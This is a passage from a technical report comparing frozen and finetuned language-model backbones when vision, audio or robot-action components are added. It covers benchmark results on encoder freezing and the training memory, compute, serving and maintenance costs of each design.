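Driess and colleagues report 0 percent performance with a frozen backbone on putting household items in a drawer and folding shirts. They attribute this to the lack of robot data in the backbone's original training. On a table-clearing task, π0, whose backbone receives the expert's gradients, needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach a similar level. Insulation also improved how well robots followed instructions, but training on both kinds of action raised computation by about 20 percent.

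The advantage was less clear on DROID, a set of tests with real robots, where the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with a margin of error of 0.09. Models without the gradient block could also follow instructions well if they trained on general image and language data, so this data may provide much of the same protection.

Instruction following is also an indirect measure of preserved knowledge, because a robot may ignore an instruction it still understands if the scenes in its training data usually revealed the task. Driess and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations between scene and task probably remain a problem. Even so, others have adopted their insulation method. *LabVLA* (2026), on robots for scientific laboratories, reports that training the backbone directly on the action expert's loss made its representations less reliable. *Vision-Language-Action Models*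 (2026), a survey, describes insulation as a general refinement for models with action experts.

Frozen backbones can sometimes work for robot control. *VLA-Adapter* (2025) used one successfully by adding learned query vectors. It explains that another system, OpenVLA-OFT, failed when frozen because its extra input vectors stayed at zero throughout training. Some reported failures may therefore come from the implementation.

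It can also matter which backbone layers the action expert uses. Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Actions*, built a model without a separate vision encoder, so its backbone processes image patches from the start. With the backbone frozen, the action expert consistently did better when it could use early layers than when it could use only late ones. After full finetuning, a mixture of early and late layers worked best. Early layers may retain edges and positions that later ones discard. Limited layer access does not explain the failure in Driess and colleagues' experiments, because π0's expert can attend to the backbone at every layer. Their encoder may already have discarded the detail, or their real-robot tasks may have been harder.

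Freezing is also easier to justify after the backbone has learned from robot data. *VLA-ZO* (2026) started from π0.5, which already had this training, and adapted only the action expert to a new camera position. This worked about as well as adapting the vision encoder, with roughly a quarter as many trainable parameters.

### The dispute over the vision encoder

In robot models, developers can also freeze the vision encoder separately, and studies disagree about whether they should. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three robot models with and without a frozen encoder. CALVIN scores are the average number of tasks completed out of five in an environment not used in training. SimplerEnv scores are the percentage of successful attempts at four tasks.

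| Backbone | CALVIN, all trained | CALVIN, encoder frozen | SimplerEnv, all trained | SimplerEnv, encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.86 | 2.86 | 48.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.06 | 2.82 | 46.8 | 25.5 |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 0.50 | 55.3 | 13.3 |

*OpenVLA* (2024) also found that training the encoder gave better results than freezing it. Similarly, in *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026), a frozen encoder scored 38 to 49 percent lower on a measure meant to predict robot success.

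Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*MAPS*, 2025) found the opposite with a smaller model that has two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. They tested it on the same four SimplerEnv tasks and on variations with new objects or surroundings.

| Frozen part | Original tasks | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| DINOv2 | 30.5 | 33.6 |
| SigLIP | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| Both vision encoders | 20.0 | 15.0 |
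| Language model | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Encoders and language model | 0.0 | 0.0 |

*To unfreeze SigLIP or not* (2026), a set of research notes, suggests that training the encoder helps a robot adapt to its training environment while freezing it helps in unfamiliar ones, so the two sides are measuring different things. The results do not fully fit this explanation, because freezing an encoder improved Huang and colleagues' scores on the original tasks too, and it hurt Zhang and colleagues' models on CALVIN, where the test environment was new.

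The quality of the fully trained model may explain more, though not everything. On SimplerEnv, freezing helped a model that had failed most of the time and harmed models that had succeeded about half the time. But Huang and colleagues found that freezing both encoders raised a much stronger model's score on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, from 83 to 92 percent. The type of encoder may also matter. Freezing only DINOv2, which is good at representing depth and shape, raised the LIBERO score to 89 percent, while freezing only SigLIP lowered it to 73 percent.

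To find out why their frozen encoders did badly, Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict robot movements from real photographs, then froze its encoder and trained the robot model as before. The SimplerEnv score rose from 27.6 to 45.7, but only if the encoder had been free to change during the first step. The original encoder evidently lacked features useful for control, and simulated graphics were not the main reason it did badly.

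MAPS, a compromise method from Huang and colleagues, pulls weights part of the way back toward their original values when an update conflicts with staying close to them. The pull is strongest in the first vision layers and falls to zero in the language layers. In tests with a real robot arm, MAPS raised success on altered tasks from 22.5 to 52.5 percent, although with only ten attempts per task. On SimplerEnv, it scored 30.0 on the original tasks and 35.8 on the variations, close to the results from freezing DINOv2.

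Developers can also leave a general model unchanged and have it direct the robot as an agent. In a 2026 simulated household robotics competition, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) used a trained robot model for most tasks but gave 14 to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra. The agent could solve some tasks that the robot model could not.

### How far the new task is from the original training

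In every case, a frozen backbone keeps its text-only behaviour exactly if text prompts do not use the new weights. The same is true of the audio and thermal adapters for embedding models. Unsuitable finetuning also causes damage repeatedly. It led to HellaSwag losses in LMFusion, made robots ignore instructions, and temporarily destroyed ordinary English in Janus-Pro. Extra capacity inside the layers helps with image generation, as it does with image input.

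Whether a frozen backbone is good enough for the new task depends much more on the case. Answering a spoken question takes little beyond accurate transcription. Image generation requires new weights throughout the network or a separate generator that already works. A frozen backbone that had never trained on robot data failed at real robot tasks, but one already trained on such data could stay frozen during later adaptation.

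This order suggests that freezing hurts performance more as the new task moves further from the original training, but no study has measured that distance on a common scale. The distance also varies within a modality. In a speech recording, for example, the words are closer to text than the speaker's tone is. A developer may learn more by checking whether the frozen features contain the information a task needs. As a first test, the developer could train a small classifier to predict an object's position or a speaker's emotion from those features. This would take little compute, but a positive result would not show that the backbone can use the information.

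## What does each choice cost to train, run and maintain?

Freezing the backbone greatly reduces the memory needed for training, but it saves at most about a third of the training computation when trainable parts, such as a projector, sit below the frozen layers. The computation needed to run the finished model depends mainly on where image features enter the network, so freezing does not reduce it. The work of maintaining the model depends largely on whether training has changed the text path.

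### Training memory

AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. In mixed-precision training, most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers. The algorithm also keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight, because rounding to 16 bits would erase very small updates. Each trained parameter then takes up about 16 bytes:

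- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit copy
- 8 bytes for the two running averages

A frozen parameter needs only its 16-bit weight, which takes 2 bytes. With T billion trained parameters and F billion frozen ones, the total in gigabytes is

memory = 16T + 2F

Full finetuning of an 8-billion-parameter backbone needs 128 GB of GPU memory. Freezing the backbone and training 2 billion parameters of new layers needs 48 GB, with 32 GB for the new layers and 16 GB for the backbone. Training only a 50-million-parameter projector needs about 17 GB. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB, so either frozen version fits on one, but full finetuning has to be split across at least two.

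The difference matters more for very large models. For GLM-5.2, with 743 billion parameters, the formula gives about 11,900 GB of memory for full finetuning (about 150 H100s) and 1,490 GB for training a projector (about 19).

Freezing saves less memory when the new parts are large. The 100-billion-parameter adapter for the largest Llama 3 needs 1,600 GB during training, twice as much as its frozen backbone. With LMFusion's parallel weights, freezing can use more memory than full finetuning. For an 8-billion-parameter backbone, the system holds 8 billion frozen and 8 billion trained parameters, which need 144 GB.

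These figures leave out activations, the intermediate results a network stores to calculate gradients. Freezing a matrix removes the need to store its input for that matrix's own gradient, but the network must still store the inputs to attention and nonlinear functions. Activation memory also grows with sequence length, so adding image vectors as extra positions increases it.

Developers often save memory by discarding activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. This can go wrong with adapters that run only on some inputs. Tonmoy and colleagues warn that if an adapter's gate is open during the forward pass but closed during recomputation, the gradients are wrong and the program may not report an error. They keep the gate open through both passes and have a dedicated test for this.

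### Training time

For a layer that computes y = Wx, the backward pass can involve two calculations:

∂L/∂x = Wᵀ (∂L/∂y)

∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂y) xᵀ

Training a weight matrix W requires two calculations in the backward pass. The first carries the error signal to earlier layers, and the second computes the gradient used to update W. Each takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so training W takes about three units of work in total. If W is frozen but the error signal still has to pass through it, the second calculation is unnecessary and the total falls to about two.

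Freezing layers saves at most a third of the training computation if something trainable sits below them. A projector sits below the whole backbone, so training its 50 million parameters takes about two-thirds as much computation per example as finetuning an 8-billion-parameter backbone. If all the new parts are in the upper layers, the frozen layers beneath them need only a forward pass, and the saving is larger.

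New layers inside the backbone reduce the saving, because they need all three units of work. If F is the number of frozen parameters and A the number added, the computation relative to training everything is

(2F + 3A) / (3F + 3A)

For an 8-billion-parameter backbone with 2 billion added, this is 22/30, or 73 percent.

Alayrac and colleagues measured the time for one training step of their smallest model in several versions:

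| Where the new layers are | Backbone | Total parameters | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every layer | trained | 3.2 billion | 2.42 |
| Before every layer | frozen | 3.2 billion | 1.74 |
| Before every second layer | frozen | 2.6 billion | 1.24 |
| Before every fourth layer | frozen | 2.3 billion | 1.02 |
| One in the middle | frozen | 2.0 billion | 0.87 |

Freezing shortened the step by 28 percent. The formula predicts only about 17 percent for this model, since roughly half of its trainable and frozen language parameters are new. Some of the extra saving may come from updating fewer weights. Chips that train on different examples also have to exchange gradients for every trained weight, and freezing reduces that traffic.

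Adding fewer new layers saved more time than freezing did. Placing them before every fourth layer instead of every layer cut the time per training step by 41 percent and lowered the overall score by 1.9 points. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore save more time by choosing a smaller adapter than by freezing the model.

The total cost also depends on the number of examples. Lee and colleagues began training their projector with 131,072 conversations, whereas Meta trained its image adapter on about 6 billion image-text pairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives an average of 192 text tokens per image, which allows a rough estimate for the 405-billion-parameter model. Counting two operations per parameter for each unit of work, one pass through the data takes

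6 × 10⁹ × 192 × (4 × 405 × 10⁹ + 6 × 100 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

Training the adapter took about 7 percent of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations that Meta used to pretrain the language model. Training the backbone too would have raised the adapter's total to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. So an adapter for a frozen model can still take a very large amount of compute, though far less than a new language model.

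Meta also had to solve engineering problems that don't arise with a text-only model. An image produced 2,308 tokens on average, so the cross-attention layers took more time and memory than the self-attention layers. To balance the work, Meta gave each group of chips four original layers and one new one, and put a copy of the image encoder in every group. Summing gradients in 16 bits made training unstable, so Meta used 32 bits. Storing every adapter gradient in 32 bits would require another 200 GB.

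### Longer prompts or extra layers

With a projector, every image vector passes through the whole backbone. With cross-attention, the image vectors stay outside the text sequence, but each text token passes through the added layers. Suppose that a backbone has N parameters and an adapter adds A, and that a request contains m image tokens and T text tokens, including the answer. Ignoring the attention calculations themselves, the extra operations for the image are about

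projector: 2Nm

cross-attention: 2AT

For the largest Llama 3, with N = 405 billion, A = 100 billion and m = 2,308, cross-attention and a projector need the same amount of arithmetic when T is about 9,300. Cross-attention needs less for a short question and answer, while a projector needs less when the model writes tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning.

Running time depends on memory reads as well as arithmetic. A GPU can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it generates the answer one token at a time and has to read the model's weights from memory for each one. An adapter that adds a quarter to the weights can therefore slow down every token of an answer about an image, even when the total arithmetic is lower.

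Dai and colleagues compared the training speed of their three designs on 128 H100s, using the same 34-billion-parameter backbone for each. Each sample had 1,024 text tokens and an image split into six sections plus a thumbnail. The last column is calculated from their measurements.

| Model | How the image enters | Sequence length | Samples per second | GPU-hours per million samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
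| NVLM-X | cross-attention | 1,024 | 50.6 | 700 |
| NVLM-H | thumbnail as input, details through cross-attention | 1,280 | 36.2 | 980 |
| NVLM-D | input vectors | 2,816 | 28.8 | 1,230 |

NVLM-X processed 76 percent more samples per second in training than NVLM-D. The backbone was trained in all three NVLM models (D, X and H), so the difference comes from the design, not from freezing. Sequence length does not fully explain the differences in speed, because NVLM-H was much slower than NVLM-X with only 256 more positions. Dai and colleagues also write that NVLM-X is faster at inference, but the measurements they cite cover only training. The inference advantage could shrink or disappear for long answers.

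### Can a projector design avoid the extra cost?

The arithmetic for a projector assumes that every layer must update the image vectors. In *ViCA*, Liu and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-1.5 could skip most of this work by leaving the image vectors unchanged after the projector and letting text attend to them in only eight of the 7-billion-parameter model's 32 layers. They chose the eight by measuring how much the output probabilities changed when they switched off a layer's attention to the image.

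The new design needed 4.1 percent of the original computation on images and kept 97.8 percent of the average score across nine benchmarks. Processing a prompt with an image became 3.5 times as fast and took 19 percent longer than processing the same prompt without one. With eight requests in a batch, the speedup was about tenfold. Some abilities declined more than the average suggests. For example, the score on TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs, fell from 58.2 to 55.5.

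Memory use also fell. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid recomputing them for each new word. In this model, the 16-bit keys and values for an image's 576 vectors take up about 300 MB if every layer stores them, and about 75 MB if only eight layers do.

These results don't show that the same saving is possible with a frozen backbone, because Liu and colleagues retrained LLaVA with its standard two-stage recipe, which changes the backbone. Without retraining, removing just the feed-forward updates to image vectors caused a large loss. A projector trained for the reduced design might recover some of that loss, but they did not test this.

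Other savings do not require changing the backbone. vLLM's *Encoder Disaggregation for Scalable Multimodal Model Serving* describes running the image encoder on separate GPUs, so that text-only requests skip the encoder and never wait behind image encoding. The server can also store and reuse the encoder's output for a frequently used image, such as a logo.

### One model or two?

A developer who finetunes a model on images can still offer the original text behaviour by keeping both models and sending text-only requests to the original. With a 70-billion-parameter backbone, the two models take about 280 GB in 16-bit weights. The language part of Llama 3.2 90B, which includes the added layers, takes about 175 GB and can serve both kinds of request. A projector adds almost nothing to the backbone's 140 GB.

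In the thread that mariboo started, the member of Meta's Llama team presented this as a practical benefit, since a company can use one model in production instead of switching between models. Switching is especially awkward when a user adds a picture halfway through a conversation, because the second model can't use the keys and values stored by the first and has to process the whole conversation again.

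Freezing the backbone saves the most space when several products share it. Five separately finetuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter model take 80 GB, while one frozen backbone with five 50-million-parameter projectors takes about 16.5 GB.

### Software support

An unusual architecture can be hard to run even if it needs little computation, because popular serving programs may not support it. For example, version 0.9.0 of vLLM included code for Llama 3.2 Vision's gated cross-attention layers, but according to a reply in the forum thread *Is there a plan to support cross-attention'd multimodal LLM?*, the model ran only on vLLM's old engine, which the developers were replacing. vLLM later added cross-attention to the new engine, and its release notes named Whisper, a speech recognition model, as one that could use it. The developers then removed the old engine.

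In mid-2026, vLLM's *Supported Models* listed dozens of models that take images as input vectors, including BLIP-2, LLaVA and NVLM-D, but not Llama 3.2 Vision. vLLM advised users to add unsupported encoder-decoder models through plugins. NVLM-X and NVLM-H were also missing, but this is weak evidence that they are hard to support, because NVIDIA's paper announced the release of weights only for NVLM-D.

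A company that built a product on Llama 3.2 Vision would therefore have to keep an old version of vLLM, write a plugin or use other software. If it kept the old version, it would also have to deal with that version's security flaws and missing optimizations. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* still covers the model and describes a separate way to load it for text-only use.

A projector is simple to serve because the backbone runs on its existing code and the server only has to insert extra vectors into the input. A fully finetuned model of the same design is just as easy to serve, so this advantage comes from the input-side design rather than from freezing the backbone.

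### When the text path changes

Anything that depends on the exact outputs of the old model may need checking after finetuning. For a chat model, this includes:

- benchmark results on knowledge, mathematics, programming and long documents
- tests of harmful requests, and of harmless ones that the model should answer
- prompts that users have adjusted to suit the old model
- programs that expect answers in a particular format

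A developer has to repeat these checks after every new round of finetuning. If the backbone is frozen and text-only prompts bypass the new modules, the developer can replace the text checks with a test that the outputs exactly match the original model's. Prompts with images need testing in either case, particularly for refusals, which images can weaken or strengthen.

For embedding models, Tonmoy and colleagues describe the old outputs as a contract with users, because search indexes, published benchmarks and audits all depend on them. LoRA changes these outputs when it runs on text. Search results can then get worse without an error message, because new queries still produce vectors of the right length.

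Rebuilding an index may take less computing than expected. Suppose a company has 100 million documents of 500 tokens each and a 2-billion-parameter embedding model. At two operations per parameter per token, embedding all the documents takes 2 × 10²⁰ operations. A GPU that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 280 hours, and eight would take less than two days.

Switching to the new index may be harder than computing it. The company has to keep the old index running until the new one is complete. With 2,048 numbers per document, each stored in 16 bits, an index takes about 410 GB. The company must also recover the original documents, some of which may belong to customers or no longer exist, and reset any similarity thresholds that other programs use.

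A developer who wants exact preservation has to repeat the exact-equality tests whenever the adapters or the software change. The audio adapters and connector that Tonmoy and colleagues trained have 60.6 million parameters, about 3 percent of the backbone, so training them takes little compute. Most of the additional work is making sure the gates open and close at the right times.

### What text replay requires

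Text replay protects abilities only if the developer has suitable text, and the best source is the backbone's own training data. Companies that release model weights often keep this data private, so outside developers must build a substitute. Dai and colleagues had stronger models improve the answers, and developers who do the same need permission to train on those models' outputs and enough staff to check the results.

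The extra text also takes computing time. If a share r of all training tokens comes from text-only examples, the total is 1 / (1 − r) times the number of tokens in the image examples alone. In the first stage of full finetuning for Nemotron Nano V2 VL, text replay made the total roughly 1.6 times as large, and the later text stages added to that. A frozen backbone needs neither the replay nor the later text stages, although its adapter may still need text instructions paired with images.

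### When a better backbone appears

An adapter is trained to work with the internal vectors of one backbone, so it usually won't work with a better language model that comes out later. Language models improve quickly, and a developer may want to change backbones several times a year.

An adapter trained with one version of a language model can sometimes be reused with a related version, though it may need more training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta first trained its image adapter with the pretrained language model, then replaced that model with its instruction-tuned version. The two were evidently similar enough for the adapter to be a useful starting point. Meta kept the new backbone frozen and continued to train the adapter and the vision encoder on conversations about images, then on human preferences. It also trained many versions with different settings and averaged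 the weights of the best ones.

Some of the earlier work can carry over even between unrelated models. For example, Lee and colleagues adapted Kimi K2.6's projector for GLM-5.2. Repeating the training for a new backbone is manageable with 50 million parameters, but redoing Meta's adapter training would be a major expense.

A fully finetuned model is tied to its original backbone just as closely as an adapter is, and moving to a new backbone means repeating the image training, the text replay and the tests. Freezing therefore makes upgrades easier if the adapter is small, but may offer little advantage if the adapter is very large.

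An adapter's performance can also depend on the numerical precision of its backbone. Tonmoy and colleagues found that using different precisions for training, finetuning and testing lowered performance by about 2 points. A company that compresses a backbone to save memory should therefore test the adapter again, even though the underlying model is nominally the same. Models with frozen backbones may also be worse at reading documents, so a company might need a separate text-recognition system for scanned forms.

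The table compares the main options for an 8-billion-parameter backbone. The memory figures exclude activations and the vision encoder, and the adapter sizes are examples.

| Option | Trained parameters | Training memory | Added cost for a request with an image | Text tests after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector only | 0.05 billion | 17 GB | longer sequence | exact match |
| Projector and gated adapters in each layer | 0.24 billion | 20 GB | longer sequence, about 3% more parameters | exact match |
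| Projector and LoRA, off for text | 0.1 billion | 18 GB | longer sequence | exact match |
| Projector and LoRA, always on | 0.1 billion | 18 GB | longer sequence | full set |
| Cross-attention layers, skipped for text | 2 billion | 48 GB | 25% more parameters, no longer sequence | exact match |
| Parallel weights for images | 8 billion | 144 GB | longer sequence, twice the weights in memory | exact match |
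| Full finetuning with a projector | 8.05 billion | 129 GB | longer sequence | full set |
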